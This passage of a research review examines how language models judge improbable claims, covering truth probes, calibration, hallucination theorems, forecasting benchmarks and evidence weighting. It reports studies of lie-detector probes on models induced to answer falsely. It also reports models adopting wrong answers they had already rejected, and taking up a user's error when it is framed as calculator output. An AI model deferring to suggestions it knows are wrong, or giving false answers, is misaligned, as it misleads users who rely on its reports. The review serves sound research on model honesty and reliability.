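Every model did worse than chance on the last comparison. Google's Gemma 2 9B gave the impossible sentence the higher probability in 83% of those pairs, although it got every pair right when a typical event was paired with an unrelated impossible one. The Mandarin scores on the hardest comparison ranged from 22% to 50%.

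In an analysis of the individual English items, relatedness and typicality each affected the scores after controlling for the other. The frequency of the critical word also affected them, and Michaelov and colleagues flag it as a possible confound that needs more study.

More training did not solve the problem. Researchers followed ten models from the Pythia family, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, throughout training. Scores generally improved on the other comparisons, but on the hardest one, the 12-billion-parameter model fell from 37% early in training to 29% at the end. By then, it scored 92% when comparing typical events with related impossible ones. Larger models had apparently learned more about which words belong together, and in these pairs that led them to favor the wrong description.

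The test covers only one kind of impossibility, in which a lifeless thing does something only a living thing can do. Readers can sometimes take such sentences figuratively, or as the start of a longer sentence that makes sense, but people did rate the impossible English sentences as clearly less plausible than the possible ones.

A more important limit is that Michaelov and colleagues measured the probabilities that base models gave to text, and did not ask any model whether a medication can discover a cure. A model could give "medication" a higher probability in that sentence and still answer "no" to the question. The results do show that a low text probability is poor grounds for calling an event impossible. They don't prove that the models predicted text badly, because that depends on how often people write each sentence.

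### Plausibility inside the model

A model might represent the difference between unusual and impossible events internally, even if its output probabilities obscure it. Each layer of the model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as truth, from these activations. The simplest probes are linear, meaning they measure how far the activations lie along a particular direction.

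Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for directions in a language model's activations that correspond to plausibility. They used four categories of sentence. Chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow is improbable, with fire is impossible, and with "yesterday" is inconceivable, because it makes no sense. For each pair of categories, they took matched sentences, subtracted one sentence's activations at the final full stop from the other's, and averaged the differences. This average is a direction, and a new sentence's position along it serves as a score.

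Lepori and colleagues then tested these directions on three other datasets, one of which supplied the English sentences for Michaelov and colleagues' experiment. They class a medication that discovers a cure as inconceivable, not impossible. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions separated the categories as well as sentence probability did, and sometimes much better. This held even for the pairs designed to mislead. Results were mixed in smaller models, where sentence probability did better for some distinctions.

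The distinction between improbable and impossible events developed last, appearing only in larger models, later in training and in deeper layers. The directions also reflected human judgments. People tended to disagree about sentences that fell between two clusters.

A model can therefore contain a fairly good estimate of an event's plausibility and still assign a misleading probability to text describing the event. That estimate is closer to a prior than text probability is, because it depends less on which words tend to occur together. But a true report of an improbable event should still score as improbable, so the estimate can't settle whether a claim is true. Finding a direction in a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses it to answer questions. Lepori and colleagues have only preliminary evidence on this point. When they shifted a model's activations along the directions,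 the text it generated changed.

### Separating truth from likelihood

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a direction that represents truth in the internal activations of Meta's Llama 2 models. They used short statements that were clearly true or false, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", and checked whether their probes were only detecting likely text.

In the 70-billion-parameter model, the correlation between a statement's truth and its log probability was 0.85 for plain statements about cities and 0.95 for statements about the meanings of Spanish words. A probe could therefore do well on either dataset by measuring likelihood alone. Adding "not" made the correlation negative, at −0.63 for the city statements and −0.89 for the translations. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model's most probable country is France, which makes the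 statement false.

Marks and Tegmark also built a control dataset of 10,000 texts that make no factual claims. Each text ends with either the most likely or the 100th most likely token, as ranked by a 13-billion-parameter model. A probe trained on this dataset to detect likely text was accurate on the plain translations, where likely and true nearly coincide, but did worse than chance on datasets where they conflict. Likelihood alone doesn't explain why probes trained on comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", classified the translations with over 95% accuracy in the two larger models.

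*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecked the probes against a classifier that used only the words of the statements and no activations. After training on number comparisons, the word classifier scored 49% on the translations, no better than guessing, while the probes scored 97%. The probes did less well when training used only "larger than" statements and testing used "smaller than" statements. A word classifier gets every statement in this test wrong, because the pairs of numbers that made the first kind true make the second kind false. The probe for the 13-billion-parameter model got only 7% right, so it had evidently learned something about the order of the numbers instead of truth. The probe for the 70-billion-parameter model scored 55%. Comparison with the word classifier rules out simple wording cues as an explanation for the probes' accuracy, but it doesn't rule out likelihood, because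 the word classifier did not use a language model.

Marks and Tegmark also shifted activations along their truth directions while the model labelled Spanish translations as true or false. This often changed the labels, but so did shifting activations along the likely-text direction. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the likely-text shift had 70% of the effect of a complete switch from false to true. They suggest this may be because truth and likelihood are closely correlated in the translations. They also concede that simple, uncontroversial statements can't distinguish truth from what people commonly believe.

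von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, went further by making false answers more likely than true ones. They gave Llama 3.3 70B a scoring rule that rewarded false answers, followed by examples of questions answered incorrectly. The model then gave the next false answer a higher probability than the true one. They scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 means guessing, and 0 means that the ranking is completely reversed.

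A probe trained on plain facts, much like those of Marks and Tegmark, scored 0.98, so it was not simply measuring likelihood. Some of other researchers' probes for detecting dishonesty scored much lower, down to 0.40, apparently because their training examples had made them respond partly to how likely an answer was.

The plain-fact probe failed a different test, in which the model had to answer a question such as "What is 7+6?" in square brackets and the two options were "(13)" and "[11]". The probe's score fell to 0.07 because it nearly always ranked the wrong answer that followed the instruction above the right one that broke it. Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on examples that included cases where following the instructions meant answering falsely. It scored 1.00 on both tests, as expected, since they had chosen its training examples to break these links. More impressively,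 it also scored about 0.98 at telling true answers from false ones that the model gave while playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that truth can remain linearly recoverable even when a truth probe fails, so a failed probe doesn't prove that the model has no representation of truth. If researchers fit the probe only on cases where the model follows its instructions, the probe can't distinguish the true answer from the prescribed one.

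### Why a text predictor would represent truth

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that training on text produces a direction for truth because false statements tend to appear together. In a collection of news articles, 2.1% of the event mentions that annotators felt certain about were false. If the false mentions were scattered at random, two mentions from the same article would both be false about 0.044% of the time. The actual rate was 0.09%, about twice that. A model that detects one falsehood can therefore better predict what comes next.

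They built a toy version of this situation. Each training example contains two subjects, each followed by an attribute, as in "the capital of France, Paris; Churchill's nationality, British". In a fraction ρ of the examples both attributes are correct, and in the rest both are random. A model that uses the first pair to work out which kind of example it has can predict the second attribute better. When there are very many possible attributes, the average saving in surprisal is the binary entropy of ρ:

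H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

The saving is a full bit when half the examples are correct and about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

Their small model first memorised which attribute goes with each subject, and later learned to compare that attribute with the one in the text. When the two match, they largely cancel, which leaves a shorter activation vector. The model then rescales every vector to the same length. After a true pair, this magnifies what remains, including the stored answer for the second subject, so the model predicts that answer more confidently. The rescaling also lets a linear probe separate true pairs from false ones.

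"Truth" in this toy world means the attribute that usually accompanies a subject in the training data. If large models work in a similar way, their truth directions measure agreement with the most common claims in the training text. Such a direction would be reliable for capital cities but could be wrong about a misconception that appears more often than its corrections. For a discovery made after the training cutoff, the model would have no stored answer to compare with the claim.

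Some evidence suggests that models distinguish belief from truth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) studied false claims that people accepted in earlier periods. A probe that separated these from claims also considered false at the time had a direction nearly orthogonal to that of the truth probe. But modern texts usually describe such old beliefs as mistakes, so judging claims by their agreement with the training data would also mark them as false. A falsehood that most writers still repeat is a harder case. The paper also warns that its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

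### True statements in strange wording

A truth direction is of limited use if it works only on familiar phrasing. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested this by making statements look less like ordinary text. They added typos and stray punctuation, translated statements into French and Spanish, and rearranged them into the word order used by Yoda in Star Wars. They also negated statements, which reverses their truth value. They trained new probes for each altered version, so a low score could not be explained by the probe having been trained only on clean text. They then compared the probes' AUROC with the average perplexity of the statements.

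For Llama 3.1 8B on simple true-or-false statements, all three methods of judging truth started at 0.96 or higher and got worse as perplexity rose. The standardised slope of this decline is useful for comparing conditions but doesn't give the number of points lost. It was −0.43 for a linear probe, −0.46 for a more flexible probe, and −0.64 for the model's own probabilities for the answers "true" and "false". With the flexible probe, the decline was much steeper on MMLU, a collection of exam questions (−1.76), than on TruthfulQA (−0.47). OpenBookQA, whose questions often need some reasoning, was in between (−0.77).

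Larger models didn't reliably do better. The flexible probe's slopes ranged from −0.07 for Gemma 3 4B to −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model. Questions that a model answered correctly in their original form were no less affected than the rest. Perplexity can't be the whole explanation, because translation barely raised it but did more damage than the other changes.

Haller and colleagues varied how statements were worded but not how surprising the facts were. They found that misspelling a true statement can make it harder for a probe to distinguish from a false one, which doesn't show that a surprising truth in plain English looks false. Their closest evidence on that question is a comparison of exam subjects, in which subjects with higher perplexity were not consistently more fragile. The distinction also matters for research papers, whose perplexity can be high because of unusual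 findings or unusual prose.

These results don't necessarily contradict Lepori and colleagues, who found internal directions that match human judgments of plausibility. Lepori and colleagues used short, clean sentences and asked whether an event could happen, while Haller and colleagues garbled the wording and asked whether a fact was true. A model could represent plausibility well in ordinary sentences but represent truth poorly in garbled ones.

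### One truth direction or several

Researchers have disagreed about whether models have a single direction for truth, because probes trained on one kind of statement sometimes fail on another. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that models have both general and specialised directions. They tested statements that were true or false by definition, as empirical facts, by logic, within a work of fiction, or as descriptions of ethical behaviour. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one of the five kinds worked well on the others.

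These probes did little better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55, when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. But a probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. A general direction therefore existed, and the narrower probes failed because they were trained on too limited a set of examples.

The dataset labels fictional statements such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true, although no such journey took place. If a probe trained on real-world facts also classifies these statements as true, the experiment can't show whether its direction measures agreement with familiar texts, as in Ravfogel and colleagues' toy model, or the ordinary sense in which readers call such statements true.

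Ying and colleagues then shifted activations in Llama 3.1 8B along the different directions and measured the change in the difference in log probability between the correct answer and a wrong one. The specialised directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, but they suggest that the direction best suited to detecting truth across many subjects may have little influence on which words a model produces. If so, a model could represent a statement as true and still give it a low text probability.

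Most of these experiments use facts well established in the training text. They make true statements unlikely by inserting "not", changing the spelling or rewarding false answers, so none of them isolates facts that are surprising in themselves. Researchers could adapt the design of *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), which trains probes for grammar on grammatical sentences with low probability and ungrammatical ones with high probability, so that judging grammaticality by likelihood gives the wrong answer.

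The equivalent for truth would pair surprising truths with familiar falsehoods, all in plain language. For example, it could pair "Oxford University is older than the Aztec Empire", which is true, with the common myth "Napoleon was unusually short". A probe that ranked the Oxford sentence higher, and did the same for many such pairs on subjects absent from its training, would be detecting more than likelihood. It might still only be matching statements to corrections the model had read. Testing whether a model can recognise a surprising truth it has never read requires giving it new evidence.

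## Calibration on rare facts and rare events

If a language model gives a strange report a probability of 2% and the report turns out to be true, the model hasn't necessarily made a mistake, because one in fifty of the claims it rates at 2% should be true. Only a large collection of ratings can show whether a model doubts too much or too little, and the result depends on which claims are included.

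### Calibration and resolution

A forecaster is calibrated if, for every probability p, the claims rated p are true a fraction p of the time:

P(claim is true given a rating of p) = p

Calibration is a weak requirement. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, mention a weather forecaster who announces the annual average probability of rain every day. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. The forecasts lack resolution, which is the ability to separate cases where an event is likely from cases where it isn't.

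The Brier score measures both qualities at once. For each claim, take the difference between the rating p and the outcome o (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false), square it, and average over all claims:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Lower is better, and rating everything 50% scores 0.25. On average, a forecaster gets the best score by reporting what it actually believes, which is why some researchers also use the score as a training reward. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the score splits into three parts:

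Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Claims with the same rating form a group. The calibration error is the squared gap between each group's rating and its share of true claims, averaged over claims. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share and the overall share of true claims, q. Uncertainty is q × (1 − q), which depends only on the claims.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) breaks down the Brier score of a Claude Opus model that forecast questions from the prediction market Polymarket without searching the web. On questions settled from mid-2025 onwards, the score was 0.012 (calibration error) − 0.034 (resolution) + 0.215 (uncertainty) = 0.193. The model was fairly well calibrated, but its forecasts did little to separate the events that happened from those that didn't.

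Many papers report expected calibration error instead. It sorts ratings into bins and averages the absolute gap between the mean rating and the share of true claims in each bin. It does not measure resolution, so the forecaster who always gives the annual average scores zero, the best possible result.

### When a calibrated 2% is badly wrong

Suppose a model assigns a 2% probability to each of 1,000 strange claims, and 20 of them are true. The model is perfectly calibrated on these claims, even though it gave the same 2% to the 25 that came with good documents.

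| | Claims | True | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| With good documents | 25 | 15 | 60% |
| Without good documents | 975 | 5 | 0.5% |
| All | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |

Good documents accompany 15 of the 20 true claims and only 10 of the 980 false ones. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 73, which raises the odds that a documented claim is true from 1:49 to 3:2. The model's estimates did not reflect that evidence, so they were too low for the documented claims. This error doesn't show in the average because the estimates for the 975 undocumented claims were slightly too high, and the two errors cancel exactly.

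The Brier score barely reflects the problem either. The model scores 0.0196, while one that gave 60% to the documented claims and 0.5% to the others would score 0.0110. Both scores are far better than the 0.25 a model would get by answering 50% every time, and the difference between them would be negligible in a benchmark with thousands of ordinary questions.

The remedy is to require calibration within groups, so that for every rating p and every group g on some list:

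P(claim is true given a rating of p and membership of g) = p

Computer scientists use the term multicalibration for a demanding standard that requires a forecaster to be calibrated within every group of claims on a chosen list. With a single group, this is ordinary calibration. If every claim forms its own group, only a forecaster who knows all the answers can pass. A practical test needs groups between these extremes. For strange claims, two obvious ways to form them are by the quality of the accompanying evidence and by how often people write about the subject.

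### Three ways to measure a model's confidence

Calibration also depends on how researchers measure the model's confidence. They can read it from token probabilities, for example by asking the model whether an answer is true and looking up the probability of the word "True". They can also ask the model to state a percentage, or ask it the same question many times and count how often its answers agree.

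*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared all three measures on 50 difficult science questions, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated percentages and 0.19 for token probabilities. With so few questions, the ranking could be due to chance, but none of the three was good enough to rely on alone.

Another problem with agreement is that it depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), raising the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 cut agreement from 66% to 30%. Over most of that range, the model's accuracy stayed at about 37% and its stated confidence at about 50%, so stated confidence was more stable than agreement but consistently too high.

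Still, of the confidence measures, agreement among sampled answers has the best explanation for why a text predictor might be calibrated. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers per question, grouped them by meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models were well calibrated on trivia and mathematics when they answered immediately, and small models did about as well as large ones.

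Their explanation is that correcting miscalibration is an easy way for a model to predict text better. Suppose a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. Shifting some probability to other answers would improve its predictions. Pretraining should make that correction, provided the model can tell in advance how its answers will be distributed.

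The argument applies only to questions that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues say that miscalibration on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, would be consistent with their theory. The theory likewise allows miscalibration on a surprising truth that most writers get wrong.

### Calibration after assistant training

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it published a chart showing that the pretrained model's probabilities for multiple-choice answers were well calibrated and that reinforcement learning had made them less so. Nakkiran and colleagues later narrowed down the cause by comparing three versions of a Mistral model. The version trained only to imitate good responses was better calibrated than the one also trained on people's preferences.

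Step-by-step reasoning also worsened calibration, sometimes by making models underconfident. On school mathematics, the base models' most common answer was nearly always right, but their sampled answers varied enough to make the models look unsure. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), training that rewarded correct answers raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and its calibration error from 0.312 to 0.362. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), assistants are also more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when a user supplies it.

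A finished assistant can still state good percentages. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private four-option questions. Some needed calculation or spatial reasoning, and others were nearly unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had Brier scores of 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Guessing at random and always stating 25% would score 0.1875. Five models did worse, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite the worst at 0.367.

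These scores depend partly on accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 83% of the questions correctly, so a confidence rating of 83% on every answer would already have earned it 0.143. The remaining improvement came from giving lower ratings to answers that were more likely to be wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question.

### Confidence in rarely mentioned facts

A model can score well overall and still be poorly calibrated on obscure subjects. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two OpenAI models on PopQA, a large set of factual questions, and ranked the questions by monthly views of the answer's Wikipedia page. They compared the most popular third with the least popular third, and required a guess whenever a model declined to answer.

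| | Wrong answers, popular | Wrong answers, obscure | Expected calibration error, popular | Expected calibration error, obscure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 40% | 70% | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 46% | 79% | 0.26 | 0.48 |

GPT-5 mini's calibration error on the full set was 0.13, but this figure does not represent its error on either obscure or better-known facts. The models were less accurate on obscure facts, and their confidence did not fall enough to match.

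*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) found the same pattern in shopping recommendations. Average confidence barely changed for users whose target items were the least popular, even though the share of suggestions that matched Amazon's catalogue dropped from 52% to 28% for a Mistral model and from 50% to 40% for a Claude model.

In these experiments, the models were overconfident in claims they had made up. The same insensitivity can also make a model reject a true answer. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that in multiple-choice questions, popularity acts like a prior that inflates confidence in well-known names. The models then choose a famous wrong answer over an obscure correct one, even though fame is poor evidence when the question was written to make the famous option wrong.

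### Facts seen once in training

Kalai and Vempala give a mathematical reason to expect language models to have trouble with rare facts. Their example is the sentence "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday". No rule determines whether it is true, so a model can learn it only if the fact is in its training data.

They assume that each training document contains at most one such fact, that everything in the training data is true, and that false claims of this kind vastly outnumber true ones. They also assume regularity, which means that after training, all the claims the model hasn't seen are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency in text.

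The proof uses I. J. Good and Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. The share of future reports that will state a new fact is roughly the share of existing reports whose fact appears exactly once. If half of the lunch reports in the training data describe a lunch that no other document mentions, about half of the lunch reports in the next batch of text will describe lunches missing from the training data.

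A well-calibrated text predictor must therefore reserve about half of its probability for unseen lunches. It has no way of knowing which of them took place, and almost none of the conceivable ones did, so nearly all of the reserved probability goes to falsehoods. In outline:

rate of false claims ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small corrections

The corrections shrink as the training data grows and as false claims become more numerous relative to true ones. The bound applies separately to each type of fact. Titles of journal articles appear in many places, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical need for models to invent them. The bound also assumes regularity, meaning equal expected frequency. Das and Srivastava's *Innovation* (2026) points out that, without this assumption, the bound weakens as the training data grows and eventually guarantees nothing.

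Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to question-answering models that can output "I don't know". Their proof turns the model into a fact-checker that accepts a statement if the probability the model assigns to its text is above a threshold. They prove that a calibrated model generates false statements at a rate at least about twice the checker's error rate on an equal mix of true statements and random false ones.

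Suppose the questions ask for birthdays, and the model has no information for 20% of the people. It spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates for each of them, so every date falls just below the threshold of 1 in 364. The checker then rejects all the true birthdays in this group, which make up 10% of the whole test, and the model gives wrong birthdays about 20% of the time. Moving the threshold wouldn't help, because the true date and the 364 false ones have the same probability.

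A model with a perfect memory could identify a birthday that appeared once in its training data, and the theorem uses such facts only to estimate how many others are missing from the data. But real models learn frequently repeated facts far more easily than facts they see once, and a date that the model read once and didn't retain is no easier to recognise than one it never read.

The theorem is about the text a model writes, and it defines calibration in terms of how often claims appear in text. A model that judges claims can do better. If asked whether a stranger was born on 15 June, it can answer "1 in 365" and be perfectly calibrated. Kalai and colleagues also stress that a model can avoid false statements by saying it doesn't know, though its output will then no longer match the distribution of text. Under these assumptions, no model can identify the true birthday without more evidence.

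### From hallucination to discovery

Regularity is a reasonable assumption about sandwiches, but too pessimistic about science. Chemistry makes some unknown compounds much more plausible than others. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, therefore replaced the assumption with a "frontier" of unseen claims, each with a probability between α and β of being true. A discovery is a true claim from this frontier. It follows that:

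α / (1 − α) ≤ expected discoveries / expected false frontier claims ≤ β / (1 − β)

If every candidate has between a 10% and a 30% chance of being true, a model should average between one discovery for every nine false claims and three for every seven. Uzunoglu and colleagues also prove that the probability a model gives to discoveries is at most β times the share of facts seen once, plus terms for miscalibration and sampling error. This means the same share that forces a text predictor to invent things also limits how much it can discover.

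To test this, they fine-tuned two open models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B, on data with a controlled share of examples seen once. In the materials task, an example counted as seen once if no other example combined the same chemical elements. The model received the elements, the desired properties and the crystal's geometry without the atoms' identities. It then had to name the exact formula. The test used materials added to the database after the training snapshot. In the genomics task, the model had to find the one edit to a 200-letter DNA sequence that would produce a specified pattern of activity in three cell types.

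In both tasks and for both models, discoveries increased with the share of examples seen only once. Given 16 attempts per material, gpt-oss-20b found 21.3% of the formulas when no examples were seen only once, 22.5% when half were, and 27.8% when all were. The trend persisted when the number of different element combinations was fixed, so variety alone doesn't explain it. On unseen materials from the same snapshot as the training data, false formulas increased along with the discoveries.

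Calibration affected the results as the theory predicts. When the researchers repeated the training data three or five times, calibration error grew with the share of unique examples and the benefit disappeared.

These gains are modest, on problems that other people had already solved, and the crystal geometry was taken from the known answer. Without it, the success rate with all-unique data fell to 20.6%, although the gain over data with no unique examples was about the same. Before any fine-tuning, both models assigned higher surprisal to the files describing the new materials than to those describing the old ones. A model that treated surprisal as a sign of error would therefore have rated the new materials, which it was supposed to find, as more likely to be wrong.

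### Forecasts of rare events

Rare events differ from rarely mentioned facts because people may write every day about a possible war or market crash that remains improbable. Knowing a lot about the subject therefore doesn't guarantee a good forecast.

AI forecasting in general has improved quickly. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the human lead at 0.017 Brier points, or about one year of AI progress. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system searches for current information and combines several models.

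Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024. The company has an interest in the matter because its business is superforecasting, but the institute acknowledges the same limitation. Dominus (2026) makes a sharper criticism in *The Copier Line*, noting that forecasters on ForecastBench receive the current market price for market questions. None of the 527 forecasters had demonstrably beaten that price after correction for the number of tests. A good score on those questions may therefore be due in large part to the traders who set the price.

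Without search or market prices, the four Claude models that Li and colleagues tested scored between 0.183 and 0.192 on the later Polymarket questions. Predicting the overall frequency of "yes" for every question scored about 0.216. The newer Opus model did slightly worse than the older one.

Averages like these reveal very little about improbable events, because treating such events as impossible barely changes the Brier score. If an event has a 1 in 1,000 chance, a forecaster who calls it impossible has an expected score of 0.001, while one who gives the correct probability has an expected score of 0.000999. The penalty for ruling the event out is one millionth of a point, although no later evidence can raise a prior of zero. A logarithmic score, which equals the surprisal of the outcome, gives an infinite penalty if the "impossible" event occurs.

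Checking such ratings also takes a lot of data. If 1,000 independent events are each correctly rated at 0.1%, one will happen on average, but there is a 37% chance that none will.

*Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) examined forecasts of quantities that can grow at an accelerating rate and then abruptly change course, as epidemics do. More capable models detected growth better and raised the upper end of their forecasts, including the value they gave the outcome a 10% chance of exceeding. This helped when the growth continued, but more often the outcome stayed near the middle of the range and the forecasts were too extreme. Here the stronger models gave rare outcomes too much probability rather than dismissing them. Scoring the same forecasts at a single conventional threshold did not reveal the problem, so the study recommends testing several thresholds in the upper tail or using a score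 that covers the whole distribution.

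## How models weigh new evidence against what they expected

A calibration score describes ratings that a model has already made, so it doesn't show whether the model would revise a 2% rating when given good evidence. To test that, researchers first record the probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers to a question. Then they supply something that proposes an answer, such as a document, a calculator's output or a remark from a user, and record the probabilities again.

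### The evidence-integration law

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, describe the change with a short equation. One of their examples is 4 × 28 + 15, which comes to 127, and a faulty calculator that reports 137. Write q for the model's probabilities before the report and p for its probabilities afterwards. Then:

log [p(137) / p(127)] = w × log [q(137) / q(127)] + shift

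The first term on the right is the model's earlier preference between the two answers, multiplied by the prior weight w. The second term is how much the report shifts the model toward the answer it contains.

Bayes' rule requires w to be one, because it adds the shift, which is the log likelihood ratio, to the full prior log-odds. With any other weight, a model can judge the source perfectly and still reach the wrong conclusion. The table applies different weights to the earlier yes-or-no event, where the prior odds are 1 to 999 and the witness's report has a likelihood ratio of 99.

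| Prior weight | Posterior probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.20 | 96% |
| 0.65 | 53% |
| 1 (Bayes' rule) | 9% |
| 2 | 0.01% |

Giving the prior a weight of two counts it twice, which is the mistake Earman accused Hume of making. A weight below one makes improbable claims too easy to establish. At zero, the prior has no effect and the model's conclusion depends only on the report.

Kawada and Kellis also work out how large the shift should be for a source that is right with probability r:

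shift = log [r / (1 − r)] − log ν

Here ν is the share of the source's mistakes that would be 137 when the true answer is 127. They call −log ν the "error surprise", and it depends on how the source's errors are distributed. For the lottery witness, the shift is 4.6 + 6.9 = 11.5 nats if false reports are spread evenly over the losing tickets, but only 4.6 if they all name ticket 79. (A nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) The shift doesn't include the model's prior for the proposed answer, because the first term already does.

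To separate the weight from the shift, the researchers proposed several wrong answers to the same problem, each in its own trial. The model had initially assigned fairly high probabilities to some of them and very low probabilities to others. If the log-odds of two wrong answers differ by 4 at first and by only 2 later, the weight is 0.5, regardless of the size of the shift.

### Models discount their priors

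Kawada and Kellis ran more than ten million trials on twelve models from the Llama, Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 families. The eight domains were arithmetic, word problems, linear equations, logic puzzles, physics, molecular sequences, quantum mechanics and genetics. Every model's prior weight was below one. It was between 0.20 and 0.65 for the nine models in the main arithmetic experiment, and between 0.13 and 0.69 in 51 combinations of model and domain that covered word problems, logic puzzles and physics.

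These models therefore give improbability less weight than Bayes' rule requires, rather than treating it as an extra reason for doubt. The table shows how this affects the assessment of a witness's report of a rare event. All twelve models are open-weight and have at most 70 billion parameters. The method needs access to answer probabilities, so it remains unknown how much weight the largest commercial assistants give improbability.

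The shift can also be very large, ranging from 7 to 36 nats on a subset of the arithmetic problems. Seven nats is a likelihood ratio of about 1,100, which is reasonable for a decent calculator, but 36 nats is a ratio above a thousand trillion, which is more than any calculator or person warrants.

A weight below one can be rational, however. The benchmark of one assumes that the source's mistakes are unrelated to the model's prior probabilities. If the source tends to make the same mistakes as the model, its report of a plausible answer is weaker evidence than its report of an outlandish one, because it is more likely to report the plausible answer by mistake. For example, if ν were proportional to q raised to the power 0.6, the error surprise would cancel 60% of the differences in prior log-odds, and a perfectly Bayesian model would have a measured weight of 0.4.

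This assumption would be sensible for people, who make many of the mistakes that models have learned from human writing, but less so for calculators. If it explained the results, the weights would be lower for user statements than for tool output. Kawada and Kellis found the reverse in all nine arithmetic models. The weight was between 0.30 and 0.85 when the answer came from a user, and between 0.00 and 0.44 when it came from a tool. The smaller Gemma model, Gemma 4 E4B, kept none of its earlier preference once a tool had proposed an answer.

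It is reasonable to trust a calculator more than a person's guess, but under Bayes' rule that trust should affect the shift, not the weight on the prior. The models also based their trust on the user's wording, which doesn't prove that a calculator was used. They adopted a wrong answer more often when the user wrote "my calculator showed" it than when the user wrote "I believe" it, with a median difference of 17.6 percentage points.

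Nearly all the weights are above zero, so a model's priors still have some influence, and plausible errors persuade it more than implausible ones. Gemma 4 31B adopted its own most common wrong answer in 65% of trials, compared with 6% for similar wrong answers that it hadn't produced. A Bayesian would also be more easily persuaded of plausible claims, but this becomes dangerous when the claim comes from a second language model with the same habits, because the two will agree on the same mistakes and their agreement is then very little evidence that they are right.

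Discounting its prior in favor of a wrong suggestion does more harm to a model that can solve the problem on its own. Wrong suggestions that were close to the right answer raised one model's accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6% on problems it could almost never solve, but cut its accuracy to 41% on a group of problems it otherwise always solved.

The discount compounds when evidence arrives in several messages, because the model multiplies the weight of everything earlier by w with each new message. With a weight of 0.5, the original prior counts for only an eighth of its proper value after three messages, and the first message's shift counts for a quarter. Independent reports should add up, in any order. In Kawada and Kellis's tests, a second message that agreed with the first added less than it should have, and later messages counted for more than earlier ones. The models handled exact repetition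 better, largely ignoring a message that repeated the previous one.

### Adopting answers that the model can reject

A model might accept too many wrong answers because it can't tell that they are wrong. To test this, Kawada and Kellis gave each model the same proposed answers in two kinds of conversation. In one, the model had to judge whether the answer was valid. In the other, the model had to solve the problem and was given the answer as a suggestion.

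The clearest evidence comes from the logic puzzles. In each, the model must set a list of variables to true or false so that every condition holds. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one only requires going through the conditions. When they had room to work through the problem, eleven of the twelve models rejected at least 90% of the faulty solutions. When the solutions they had rejected reappeared as suggestions, the models adopted between 93% and 100% of them, and Qwen3-32B, which had rejected every faulty solution, adopted them all.

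That check contained only faulty solutions, so a model that rejected everything would have passed it. But another test, on single conditions, included both valid and invalid cases, and eleven models scored between 67% and 100% on it. The result also held in physics and molecular biology. In the 18 combinations of model and task where the check was informative, the models adopted between 42% and 99% of the wrong answers they had rejected.

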